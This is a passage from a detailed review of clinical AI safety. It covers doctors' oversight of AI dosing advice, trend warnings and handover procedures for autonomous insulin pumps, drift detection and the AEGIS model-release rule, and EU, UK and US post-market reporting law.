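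Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommendation that the doctor believed came from an AI. The researchers had written the recommendations, and each doctor received four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which were far too high or too low.

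The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe figure rises to 92% when it includes cases where the doctor asked for senior help and would probably have been told to stop, which leaves six of the 76 unsafe recommendations. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of trials, compared with 28% for senior doctors. A junior on a night shift may therefore be a much weaker safeguard if nobody senior is available.

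Stopping a safe recommendation was not necessarily a mistake, because the doctors' own doses varied widely for the same patient. But if one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, doctors who behaved this way would stop about eight unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones of every 1,000 they saw. A hospital that counted overrides would therefore learn very little about whether the AI was getting worse.

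Trust could also change the results. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to justify acting. Signal detection theory separates how well someone distinguishes safe from unsafe advice, written *d*′, from how readily they intervene. For this experiment:

*d*′ = *z*(0.83) − *z*(0.29) ≈ 1.5

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose months of good advice make the same doctors more trusting, so that they stop only 10% of safe recommendations. With the same *d*′, they would stop about 59% of unsafe ones. The calculation is rough because it treats all 38 doctors as one person and assumes normally distributed evidence. Still, it shows that supervision can weaken considerably even when the doctors' clinical judgement does not decline.

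Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the doctors, who looked at the AI screen 37% more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. They didn't look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the chart or the patient monitor to find out what was wrong. On-screen explanations may therefore do little to help doctors catch a bad dose.

In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, first decided to stop an unsafe recommendation but then let it go ahead. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the system's benefits and limits could have prevented this, and the University of York also recommends training against over-reliance. The experiment did not test whether training works.

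*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) examined a task closer to trend monitoring. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses remotely reviewed ten past patients and rated, from 0 to 10, how concerned they were that each was heading for an emergency. They worked either without AI or with an AI that showed a predicted percentage risk, notes marking the relevant data, or both.

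Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, but that performance fell by more than 100% when the AI was most wrong. The article doesn't explain the scale behind that last figure, so it is better evidence that misleading AI does serious damage than of how much. Nearly all the participants were students, although the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience. Morey and colleagues conclude that developers should test people and AI together, on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly.

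Neither experiment shows how well clinicians notice a slow trend. The doctors made one decision about each patient, and the unsafe doses were extreme. A dose that rises by half a unit an hour never differs much from the last one, so the 83% is probably too optimistic for that case. The simulation also had no time pressure and few competing demands. On the other hand, a nurse who has cared for a patient all night has context that the doctors assessing a mannequin lacked.

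A better test would follow one simulated patient for several hours, raise the dose in small steps and record when the participant intervened. Hospitals could run a version of this test, because the University of York guidance already advises them to rehearse hazardous scenarios in simulation and on the ward.

### Alarm fatigue and the case for earlier warnings

Infusion pumps already contribute to alarm fatigue. Nyarko and Giuliano (2025), in *Beyond Monitors*, conclude that smart pumps produce an unacceptably high number of technical alarms unrelated to changes in the patient. Clinicians would have to notice a trend warning from the same device among these alarms.

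People who favour trend warnings argue that they disrupt staff less because they leave time to respond. In patient A's case, the warning came nearly two hours before the dose was expected to reach its soft limit, so a nurse could finish what she was doing and check the line on her next visit, whereas an alarm at the limit would interrupt her.

The objection is that the new warnings would add to the existing alarms without replacing them. The slope rule described earlier gave each user about four false warnings a week. If an intensive care unit used it on all 16 of its patients, staff would get about 67 false warnings a week. At ten minutes each for a visit and a blood test, these would take about 11 hours of nursing time. That is far fewer than the thousand or more alarms a professional may face in a shift, but each warning would take more work than silencing an alarm.

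The Stanford monitor would be a lighter burden. The hospital performed 8,935 head scans between July and November 2024, or about 58 a day. At the false alarm rates for 15% prevalence, which is close to the hospital's average, radiologists would make about one unnecessary review a day.

The objection is convincing if every trend warning makes a sound, but weaker if the hospital uses the lead time to choose how to deliver the warning. When the system forecasts that a trend will cross the handover point in three hours, it can show a silent warning on the screen that the nurse reads at her next check. If nobody has acknowledged the warning as that point approaches, the system can send her a message and then sound an alarm. The hospital can compare the number of false trend warnings with the number of limit alarms that earlier action prevented, and drop the rule if the total burden of warnings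 and alarms grows without benefiting patients.

CONCERN, a system that monitors patients rather than AI, provides some encouraging evidence. It calculates an hourly risk score from changes in how often nurses assess a patient, since nurses tend to look more closely at patients who worry them. *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, reports that CONCERN led to faster interventions and better outcomes in a trial that randomised groups of patients. This suggests that regular scores can help before a crisis. But the score could lose some of the information it needs if an automatic pump led nurses to visit less often.

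How a screen presents a warning can matter as much as when it appears. In the nursing experiment, the AI's prediction was a solid red bar, which outweighed the notes that pointed to contrary evidence. A trend display that showed only a red bar could have the same effect, with a false forecast drawing attention away from a loose needle. A safer design might plot the dose and the blood sugar together, with the limits, the range of the forecast and the time of the last independent blood test. Wording matters too. Instead of advising a radiologist to have increased confidence in a negative result, the Stanford monitor could show that about three in 100 such scans still contain a haemorrhage.

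## Handing control to a clinician in time

A trend warning helps a patient only if someone acts on it soon enough. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human-machine interaction*, another part of the SAM project's guidance, breaks handing over control of an autonomous infusion pump into four questions: when, to whom, what to hand over and how. York's advice on change during operation adds rules that apply during and after the transfer. The project did not have any real takeovers to time, so the evidence on response speed comes from ordinary hospital alarms.

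### When: how long a takeover takes

The insulin example used assumed times of 15 minutes for a nurse to notice the warning, reach the patient, understand the problem and act, and an hour for the treatment to work.

Staff can take most of the 15 minutes to notice a warning. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 396,011 monitor alarms recorded in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity alarms after a median of 132 seconds, but they took 878 seconds (almost 15 minutes) or longer to confirm a quarter of the low-severity alarms. A warning about a slowly rising dose would probably be classed as low severity at first.

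In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) measured how long nurses took to reach a patient by filming the rooms of ten premature babies in a Dutch intensive care unit. The nurses carried handheld devices that received every critical alarm. For about a third of the alarms, a nurse was already in the room. For the rest, a nurse arrived within 90 seconds only 26% of the time, and the median for those arrivals was 55 seconds. That median excludes later arrivals, so the typical time for all alarms must be longer.

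This doesn't mean the nurses neglected the babies. The typical low-oxygen alarm stopped by itself after ten seconds, and nurses checked their handhelds and considered what they knew about the baby before deciding whether to go. A nurse who receives a dose warning will probably decide in the same way.

Staff can perform simple bedside actions very quickly. In *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times*, Waterson and Bedner (2019) examined the event logs of 1,183 pumps made by their employer, BD. They measured how long staff took to restart four drugs that support the heart and blood pressure after an alarm stopped the infusion. The median was 7.5 seconds in general intensive care and 17.5 seconds in neonatal intensive care. With times that short, the nurse must often have been next to the pump already.

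The slow responses matter more for safety. In neonatal units, the mean response time was 59 seconds, more than three times the median. The slowest response in the published table took over seven minutes, but some described in the text took more than 13. These drugs have half-lives of one to three minutes, so a patient's blood pressure could collapse during such a delay.

None of these studies measured how long staff took to understand a problem. For a rising insulin dose, this may be the longest stage, because the nurse has to inspect the line, check the feed and the drug chart, and run a blood test. A hospital should therefore time whole takeovers on its own ward, including at night, and base its rule on the slow ones, because half of all takeovers would be late if it used the median.

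### What driver studies show about warning time

Researchers have studied takeovers much more closely in cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then prompt the driver to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, combined results from 129 studies. That meta-analysis found that drivers with more warning took longer to respond but performed better, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026).

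Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that giving drivers more warning before a takeover helps only up to a point. Drivers with very little time tended to overreact, and drivers could mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The review proposes setting the warning time at the predicted takeover time plus a buffer.

Hospitals can use this general pattern, but not the times. Across 520 takeovers in the literature, drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds. A driver is already at the controls with the road in view, and these studies measure only until the first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake. A nurse may be two rooms away with another patient, and has to do more than touch the pump to bring blood sugar under control. Insulin also takes time to work, while a car responds to its brakes at once.

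### The costs of handing over early

A hospital could avoid late handovers by having the pump call a nurse at the first sign of uncertainty. But each call interrupts someone, and the nurses in the Dutch study said that alarms already interfered with their other duties. The clinician may also manage the patient's treatment less well than the machine did.

*Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* reports a randomised trial in which patients having planned surgery received three anaesthetic drugs from either the researchers' own automatic system or anaesthesiologists. Sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation were adequate 87% of the time under automatic control and 65% under manual control.

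*Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system based on dynamic predictors* compared an automatic system with 20 anaesthesia practitioners treating simulated bleeding. The system intervened earlier and kept the simulated heart's output higher and steadier, but blood pressure was no different.

Both comparisons probably make a justified handover look worse than it is. They cover whole operations or scenarios, while a pump alerts a clinician when its control is failing. They are more relevant to false warnings, where the pump would have worked well without help.

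Clinicians can also lose skills that they rarely use. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) cites an observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. Without the AI, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become bowel cancer, was 6 percentage points lower. The article suggests that clinicians do a minimum amount of work unaided, much as airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when the workload is low or the weather is good. An intensive care unit could schedule practice handovers for quiet afternoons, when an unnecessary handover would do little harm and would keep nurses in practice. An unnecessary handover at 3 a.m. could take a nurse away from a sicker patient.

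An AI system does not always need to hand over control when it is uncertain. In one of York's examples, a pump is 70% confident that a patient should move to a different insulin dosing scale. It makes the change and displays an "uncertainty marker". This avoids an interruption, but it protects the patient only if someone sees the marker and checks the decision.

### To whom, what and how

The request should go to someone who can reach the patient quickly and has the authority to change the treatment. This is usually the patient's nurse, who may be busy. In the Dutch survey, 52% of nurses wanted alarms to go to a "buddy" colleague while they prepared medicines or cared for a patient, but they rarely told the buddy when they were starting such a task. A pump's request therefore has to pass to the colleague automatically if the first nurse does not accept it.

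Besides the pump's past doses and forecast, York would show the nurse the reason for the alert. The FDA would add the history of vital signs and how to resolve the problem. For patient A, whose dose had risen steadily to 6.3 units an hour, the message might read:

- Insulin up from 4.0 to 6.3 units an hour in four hours; blood sugar steady at 8 mmol/L.
- Could reach the soft limit of 8 units an hour in about two and a half hours.
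- Last independent blood test: five hours ago.
- Not visible to the pump: feeds, steroids, drugs dissolved in dextrose.

The last line is important because it directs the nurse to causes that the pump cannot detect.

York's alert in the electronic record reaches only someone who is looking at a computer, so a message to a handheld device is a useful addition to that alert and the audible alarm. The handover also needs explicit confirmation. Nurses in the Dutch study paused 7% of the alarms that sounded while they were out of the room, so a silenced alarm does not show that anyone is on the way. The pump should keep sending alerts until someone accepts the handover request, and it should stay in control until that person confirms at the bedside that they have taken over.

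The FDA also advises manufacturers to consider whether users can access the programming they need and have enough training to respond safely. For example, a nurse who arrives in time may still be unable to act if changing the rate requires a supervisor's code.

### Stepping automation down by degrees

Control doesn't have to pass to the nurse all at once. Ong and colleagues describe a rule from aviation: pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing reduce it step by step, or switch it off completely, until they understand the situation again. On an insulin pump, the levels might be:

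1. **Automatic:** the pump sets the dose within its limits.
2. **Restricted:** the pump may lower the dose, but a nurse must approve any increase.
3. **Advisory:** the pump suggests a dose, and the nurse sets it.
4. **Manual:** the nurse follows the ward's protocol without the pump's advice.

A gradual reduction gives the nurse time to find the cause. In restricted mode, for instance, the pump can still cut the insulin if blood sugar starts to fall while she checks the line.

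The objection is that partial automation can leave people unsure who is in charge. Ong and colleagues describe the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco. The pilots relied on the automatic throttle to maintain speed, but did not realise they had set up the automation wrongly, and the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air. Similarly, a nurse could expect a pump in restricted mode to raise the insulin dose while the pump waits for her approval. The dose would not increase, and the patient's blood sugar would climb.

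The FDA calls this problem mode confusion, and recommends that devices show their current mode and notify the user when it changes. This helps only if the nurse looks at the screen. The more modes a pump has, the more chances for a mistake, so a ward might use only the automatic, restricted and manual modes. In each mode, staff should know who sets the next dose. If the sensor might be wrong, the nurse should switch straight to manual control, because the restricted and advisory modes both rely on the sensor's readings.

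*Flight rules for clinical AI* is an opinion article by doctors and Lufthansa flight safety staff and does not report a test of stepwise reduction in hospitals. It acknowledges that patients vary far more than aircraft, and that aviation's safety governance is better funded and more centralised than healthcare's.

### What the pump does while it waits

While a handover is being arranged, the pump is in its transfer state. The University of York lists three options for this state: the AI can keep adjusting its output, hold it steady, or return to the last output known to be good. The hospital also has to decide how long this state may last.

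Each option can be dangerous, depending on why the dose rose. The next table uses invented numbers. The pump is giving 8 units an hour when it requests help, and its last known good dose was 4. Blood sugar starts at 8 mmol/L, and nobody comes for two hours. As in the earlier saturation example, each unit an hour above or below the dose needed changes blood sugar by 0.5 mmol/L every hour.

| What is happening | Continue | Hold at 8 units | Return to 4 units |
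|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's need keeps growing by 0.58 units an hour each hour | 8.0 | 8.6 | **12.6** |
| Staff stop the feed, and the need falls to 4 units | 8.0 | **4.0** | 8.0 |
| The sensor sticks at a falsely high reading, and the real need is 4 units | **2.0** | 4.0 | 8.0 |

*Blood sugar in mmol/L after two hours. Bold marks the worst result in each row.*

In the first row, returning to the old dose leaves a patient who needs more insulin with half the dose. In the second, holding the dose is worst because the patient is no longer absorbing sugar from the feed. In the third, continuing is worst because the pump responds to the false reading by going straight to its hard limit of 10 units. The table makes continuing look better in the second row than it would be in practice, since a real pump would need time to detect the falling blood sugar, and insulin already given would go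 on working.

The last known good dose can be higher than the current one. If the pump had been cutting the insulin from 8 to 4 units because the patient needed less, returning to 8 would cause the same dangerous fall in blood sugar as holding the dose does in the second row. The hospital also has to define "last known good dose", for example as the last dose at which an independent blood test was in range.

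The cause will usually be unknown when the pump requests help, so a mixture of options may be safest. In restricted mode, the pump would hold the dose in the first and third rows and cut it in the second. Blood sugar after two hours would be 8.6, 8.0 and 4.0. The 4.0 is still too low, but restricted mode avoids the worst result in every row.

A short time limit makes an even bigger difference. After 30 minutes instead of two hours, the three worst results in the table would be 9.0, 7.0 and 6.5 mmol/L, and none of them is an emergency.

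Other drugs may need a different transfer state. Noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, has a half-life of two to three minutes, so returning to a much lower dose could become dangerous long before a nurse arrives.

### When nobody answers

Waiting for a reply reduces the time left for treatment. The earlier rule's 135-minute threshold leaves no time to ask a second person.

Suppose the pump gives the patient's nurse five minutes to accept, then a colleague five minutes, and then the nurse in charge and the doctor on call another five. The rule has to allow for those 15 minutes, so the threshold becomes 150 minutes. At patient A's 6.3 reading, the lower estimate of the time to the soft limit was 148 minutes, so the first warning would come at that reading, an hour earlier than before.

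A central display can help when the patient's room is out of sight. Waterson and Bedner cite a neonatal unit where response times to critical infusion alarms fell by 31% after the hospital introduced central monitoring. The hospital changed the environment at the same time, so the display may not be the only cause of the improvement.

If nobody has taken over by the end of the transfer state, the pump cannot safely switch off, because the patient might then get no insulin. Staying in restricted mode indefinitely is also unsafe if the sensor is wrong. A doctor could prescribe an emergency insulin rate before automatic control begins, and the pump would switch to that rate and call the hospital's emergency team. The rate should be cautious, because very low blood sugar can cause harm faster than high blood sugar.

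The MiniMed 780G does this at home by delivering basal insulin for four hours without sensor readings. Four hours may be reasonable for someone who manages their own diabetes, but it would be far too long in intensive care.

### After the handover

Once the AI has given up control, York's "safe state" allows it to switch off or stay in "hot standby", ready to take control back. In standby, an insulin pump might keep reading the sensor and calculating doses without giving them. The nurse could compare its calculations with her own decisions, and control could return to the pump smoothly. But she might mistake a calculated dose for one the patient has received. If the sensor is faulty, a pump that keeps learning in standby will also learn from false readings. Standby therefore makes sense when the patient's condition caused the handover, but switching off is better when staff suspect the sensor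 or the software.

York also requires criteria for re-engaging the AI, but leaves hospitals to choose them. Staff need to know why the handover happened and whether the cause has gone. A normal blood sugar is not enough, because it may only reflect the nurse's good care. The criteria also have to be stricter than the trigger for a handover. If the pump triggers a handover as its dose approaches 8 units and may restart at 7.9, control could keep passing back and forth.

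The pump also needs a record of any insulin the nurse gave by hand. Suppose she gives six extra units and restarts automatic control ten minutes later. The patient's blood sugar is still high because the insulin has barely begun to work. Without a record of those units, the pump may add more, and the combined dose could push the blood sugar too low. The FDA recommends that the device prompt the user to enter any treatment given by hand before automatic control resumes.

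Clinicians and investigators both read the audit log. York recommends that the log identify the clinical variables, environmental conditions and system settings that influenced the AI's learning, and notes that a clinician must be able to take in the situation quickly. The FDA wants enough detail for investigators to find the root cause of a failure. A nurse at the bedside can't read thousands of entries, so the pump should show a one-screen summary and keep the full log for investigators. The log should also record the times of the takeover request, its acceptance, the clinician's arrival at the bedside and the transfer of control, so that the hospital can measure its own takeover times.

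### An example procedure

The following procedure applies these choices to the insulin case. The times and limits are illustrations that clinicians would have to review.

| Stage | Trigger | What the pump does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | The dose is clearly rising and could reach the soft limit within 150 minutes | Stays in automatic mode; shows a silent warning on its screen and the nurse's handheld | The nurse reviews the warning at her next check |
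| Request | 90 minutes are left and nobody has reviewed the warning | Enters restricted mode and sounds an alarm; calls the nurse, a colleague after 5 minutes, and the nurse in charge and the doctor after 10 | The first person to accept goes to the bedside |
| Assessment | Someone arrives | Shows the reason, dose history, forecast and total insulin given | She runs an independent blood test and checks the line, feed and new drugs |
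| Decision | Within 15 minutes of acceptance | Follows the choice: automatic, standby or off | She confirms on the screen who sets the next dose |
| No takeover | 30 minutes have passed since the request | Switches to the prescribed emergency rate; keeps sounding the alarm | The emergency team responds |
| Manual control | The nurse has taken over | Gives only the dose she sets | She follows the ward's insulin protocol |
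| Re-engagement | Staff have corrected the cause, the sensor agrees with a blood test, and the need for insulin has been stable for two hours | Requests a record of all insulin given by hand, then restarts | The nurse and doctor approve the restart |
| Review | The next working day | Supplies the full log | The team checks the times and looks for near misses |

For patient A, the silent warning appears at the 6.3 reading, with about 148 minutes left. The nurse has almost an hour to review it before the pump sounds an alarm. She finds that the line is intact, the blood test agrees with the sensor, and a doctor started the patient on steroids that morning. The patient does need more insulin, so the doctor approves a higher soft limit and the pump stays in automatic mode. The log records the new limit, so a reviewer can see whether staff keep raising it.

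The rehearsals that the University of York recommends could use the three situations in the transfer-state table, with the nurse busy elsewhere when the request comes. Observers would time each stage and note whether she found the cause. They could also pause the exercise and ask her who is setting the dose, which would reveal any confusion about the mode.

Several successful takeovers are not enough to show that the procedure is reliable. If 29 nurses each complete one takeover within 15 minutes, the hospital can be 95% confident that at least 90% of takeovers under those conditions would be that fast. If one nurse is late, the hospital needs 46 takeovers in total to reach the same conclusion.

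People may respond faster in a simulation because they expect something to happen. Liang and colleagues found that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Ong and colleagues suggest "surprise breaks" from AI to test whether staff can work safely without it. Hospitals could hold some of these breaks at night, with extra staff nearby to protect patients.

Regular repetition is also important because new staff arrive and skills fade. According to Ong and colleagues, Europe requires pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years. Once the pumps are in use, the hospital can collect response times automatically. The ward system in *The effect of an IoT-based intelligent infusion monitoring system* already does this for ordinary infusions by recording the time from each alert until a nurse resolves it at the bedside.

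## Restricting, withdrawing and reporting a drifting system

When a control chart signals a change across all the patients an AI system serves, rather than in one patient a nurse could check, the hospital has to find out what changed and decide whether to keep the system running in the meantime.

Staff should check the data feed first, because a broken feed can look like almost any other fault, and they can check for changed units, missing values, old results and new software versions in an afternoon. For example, if a laboratory switches from reporting blood sugar in millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre, a healthy 5.5 arrives as 99, and a risk score may flag the patient as an emergency. Staff can also rerun stored cases from the baseline period. If a locked system gives the same answers as before, the cause lies in the new data, the patients or their care.

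Splitting the results by ward, machine, software version and patient group also helps. The Scottish breast-screening researchers compared machines and traced the jump in recalls to a software upgrade. The table matches common findings to responses.

| What the hospital finds | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| The patients are sicker, but accuracy has held | Closer watching, with larger audits for a few weeks |
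| The system fails only on one scanner or in one patient group | Narrower use, leaving out that scanner or group |
| The system still ranks patients correctly, but its threshold or probabilities no longer fit | Recalibration |
| The fault began with a new version of the system | Return to the earlier version |
| The system misses serious disease and nobody knows why | Suspension |

Returning to an earlier version helps only if the system itself changed. If a locked algorithm performs worse because a new variant of a virus has appeared, there is no better version to go back to. Recalibration usually requires the manufacturer's involvement, because a hospital that changes a threshold on its own may be using the device outside its instructions. In the United States, a manufacturer can agree with the FDA in advance on a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes it may make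 without a new application.

None of these responses helps the patients the system has already assessed. In the earlier example of a slowly rising alert rate, the CUSUM signalled on about day 14, after the system had assessed about 2,800 patients. If the fault is in an image reader that clears scans without a radiologist, somebody has to decide which of those scans a radiologist should now read, starting with the patients for whom a delay matters most.

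### Why suspension needs its own safety check

Switching a system off looks like the cautious choice, but it can harm patients if staff have come to depend on the system. Suppose 100 patients a month develop sepsis in a hospital that introduced an AI alert two years ago. Before then, nurses screened every patient by hand on each shift. They have since stopped. (The numbers are invented.)

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught early, per 100 |
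|---|---|
| Screening by hand, before the AI | 60 |
| AI working well | 80 |
| AI after drift | 50 |
| AI off, no screening by hand | 40 |
| AI off, screening by hand restored | 60 |

The drifting AI is worse than the care it replaced, so a committee that compared 50 with 60 might switch it off the same day. Staff would then catch only 40 cases. Restarting the screening first and switching the AI off once the screening works is safer, though the restart may take a week or two of training and extra shifts. The hospital can then leave the AI running silently to measure whether a repair has succeeded.

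This order suits a system that fails by missing patients. It would be wrong for a pump that is giving too much insulin, because every hour of delay adds to the harm. In that case, the ward should return to its manual protocol at once.

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend that before a tool goes into use, the hospital write down the safety thresholds, the plan for pausing or disabling the tool, the substitute workflow staff will follow while it is offline, and the names of the people who make the final safety decisions. The paper draws on a workshop and interviews with health systems, developers and regulators, and finds no widely adopted practices for keeping patients safe when clinical AI is in use. A written plan can also go out of date, and it doesn't show whether staff can still follow a substitute workflow they haven't used for two years, so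 the hospital needs to rehearse that workflow, as it would for a power cut.

### AEGIS: a rule for releasing and rejecting models

*AEGIS*, from the Karolinska Institute, gives an explicit rule for some of these choices. It is meant for systems that a developer retrains repeatedly. After each retraining, it assesses whether the new model is fit for release and, separately, whether the model already in use is still safe.

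In the sepsis demonstration, the rule tests each candidate on a fixed set of patients and works through four decisions in order:

1. **Reject** if sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients the model finds, is below 0.65.
2. **Clinical review** if sensitivity is below 0.66, if specificity (the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone) is below 0.60, or if sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model.
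3. **Conditional approval**, with closer monitoring, if between 30% and 70% of 34 patient features have shifted significantly, or if the candidate raises concerns about fairness or explainability.
4. **Approve** in all other cases.

The alarm on the released model goes off if sensitivity in the newest batch of patients falls below 0.65 or falls 0.02 to 0.03 below the model's result on the fixed set, or if more than 90% of the features in that batch have shifted.

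The design's most useful feature is that it keeps the two questions separate. An alarm means that the old model is no longer safe to use. If the new model has been approved, a replacement is ready, but if it has been rejected, neither model is safe and the hospital has to fall back on care without the AI.

The researchers tested the rule on the records of 20,336 patients from one hospital and kept 4,067 of them as the fixed test set. They ran 11 iterations, numbered 0 to 10. The first six used ordinary data from that hospital. For the last five, the researchers chose or altered the data to produce particular decisions. In the table, the drift score is the share of features that shifted.

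| Iteration | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Drift score | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 0.723–0.753 | 0.926–0.933 | 0.922–0.924 | 0 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.922 | 0.412 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | First hospital only | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0.922 | 0 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme values | 0.697 | 0.956 | 0.920 | 1.000 | Approve | Yes |
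| 9 | First hospital only | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.919 | 0.029 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted measurements and diagnoses | 0.428 | 0.999 | 0.912 | 1.000 | Reject | Yes |

Iteration 8 does not follow the stated rule. The candidate's sensitivity was 0.026 below the first model's 0.723, more than the tolerance of 0.015, so it should have gone to clinical review. The iteration 7 candidate did go to review, although its sensitivity was slightly higher than iteration 8's. The thresholds also leave a gap. If 80% of features shifted, the drift would exceed the range for conditional approval without triggering the alarm, so a candidate that passed the other checks would get full approval.

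The tolerance is very narrow. About 8.8% of the patients in the first training set had sepsis. If the test set was similar, it contained about 360 sepsis patients, and a difference of 0.015 amounts to five or six of them. Sensitivity rose by 0.022 between iterations 0 and 1, without any drift, because the researchers retrained the model on more patients. A fall of 0.021 at iteration 7 is therefore hard to distinguish from the ordinary effect of retraining. *AEGIS* recommends confidence intervals for small samples in real use, but its demonstration compared single figures.

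The AUC values suggest that most of the change in sensitivity and specificity came from the alert threshold. Whenever sensitivity fell, specificity rose, and the AUC hardly changed. The rejected model at iteration 10 had an AUC of 0.912, so it still ranked patients almost as well as the first one. Rejecting it was right, because at its threshold it missed more than half of the sepsis cases. But a new threshold might have restored much of the lost sensitivity, and recalibration is not one of the four decisions.

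Iteration 10 also shows why the data feed should be checked first. The researchers had reversed 80% of the positive diagnoses and 30% of the negative ones in the new batch. No model could score well against those records, so the alarm is weak evidence about whether the released model was still good. A hospital that suspended its AI over mislabelled records would lose a working system. The simulation also added every batch to the training data whatever the decision, so the 25,000 corrupted records would have made up about half of the training data for any later candidate.

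### Did the drift come before the loss of accuracy?

The paper claims that AEGIS "consistently detected distributional drift before observable performance degradation". The table provides little support for this claim. At iteration 7, sensitivity fell while the drift score was zero. At iterations 8 and 10, the drift and the released model's failure appeared in the same batch, so detecting the drift gave no advance warning.

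The best evidence for the claim is iteration 6, where the drift score rose one round before sensitivity fell. The researchers attribute the fall to the second hospital's patients, who had stayed in the training data. If they are right, a warning about new training data can come before the model gets worse. This is useful to developers who retrain their models, but it does not apply to a locked algorithm, which does not learn from new patients.

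In a real hospital, the drift score would often be available first, because confirmed diagnoses take longer. The simulation could not show how often drift is followed by a loss of accuracy, since the researchers chose each disturbance to produce a particular outcome. They call all the thresholds illustrative and describe the work as a proof of concept, not a clinical evaluation.

A second demonstration used a more natural change. The researchers trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans taken after treatment, then gradually added scans taken before surgery. They measured the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's on a scale from 0 to 1. The seventh model reached 0.742 on the 200 test scans. The rule required each new model to match the best one released so far, so it rejected the next five candidates, although all five scored above the safety floor of 0.676.

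This rule prevents a slow decline through a series of small, acceptable losses, but it can also turn a lucky result into a permanent standard. Scores varied between scans, giving each average a standard error of about 0.02, and the first rejected model scored only 0.019 lower. Because both models read the same scans, the comparison is more precise than those standard errors suggest, but the rule did not include a test of whether the difference could be due to chance.

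### Legal duties to monitor and report

Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation deals specifically with trends. It requires manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may lead to unacceptable risks. The manufacturer must compare the figures with the frequency or severity it expected, and its surveillance plan must state the statistical method and the observation period. The expected level, method and period correspond to the baseline, chart and window in earlier sections, and the regulation lets the manufacturer choose them.

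The rule depends on an accurate count of errors. Suppose a manufacturer expects an image reader to miss 50 cancers in 10,000 scans, and the true number rises to 80. That increase is far beyond chance. But if hospitals notice and report only one miss in ten, the manufacturer sees eight where it expected five, and chance alone would produce eight or more about one time in eight. The increase would not be statistically significant, so nobody would have to report it.

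The EU AI Act adds duties for hospitals, which it calls deployers. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, list the main ones for high-risk systems, which include most clinical AI. Hospitals must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates and keep its logs. Developers, or providers, must run their own monitoring system after release. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

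Article 26 of the Act also requires a hospital to stop using a system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk beyond what is acceptable, even when staff use it as instructed. The hospital must also inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The article does not provide time to restart manual screening, so a hospital without a tested substitute could have to choose between breaking the law and giving patients worse care.

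The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which Dennstädt and colleagues said would apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation's own reporting duties already apply.

Great Britain brought in new post-market rules for medical devices on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan for each device, report most serious incidents within 15 days, down from 30, and report significant upward trends in less serious incidents. Because these duties fall on manufacturers, a hospital whose chart signals a drift has to tell the manufacturer before the trend rule can work.

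The American system depends more on individual events. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. A 2025 FDA draft guidance encourages manufacturers to submit a plan for monitoring an AI's performance but does not generally require one (Coleman and Pencina, 2025, *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*). The agency can order surveillance of a device already on the market, but only in specific circumstances.

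In September 2025, the FDA invited comments on measuring how AI devices perform in practice, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. In August 2026, it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that produce text or other content. Under the paper's approach, as summarised by Covington (2026), another law firm, risk rises as software becomes more directive or autonomous and as the consequences of a wrong output become more serious. Monitoring after release would be proportionate to that risk. But *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The discussion paper contains 26 questions and creates no new duty.

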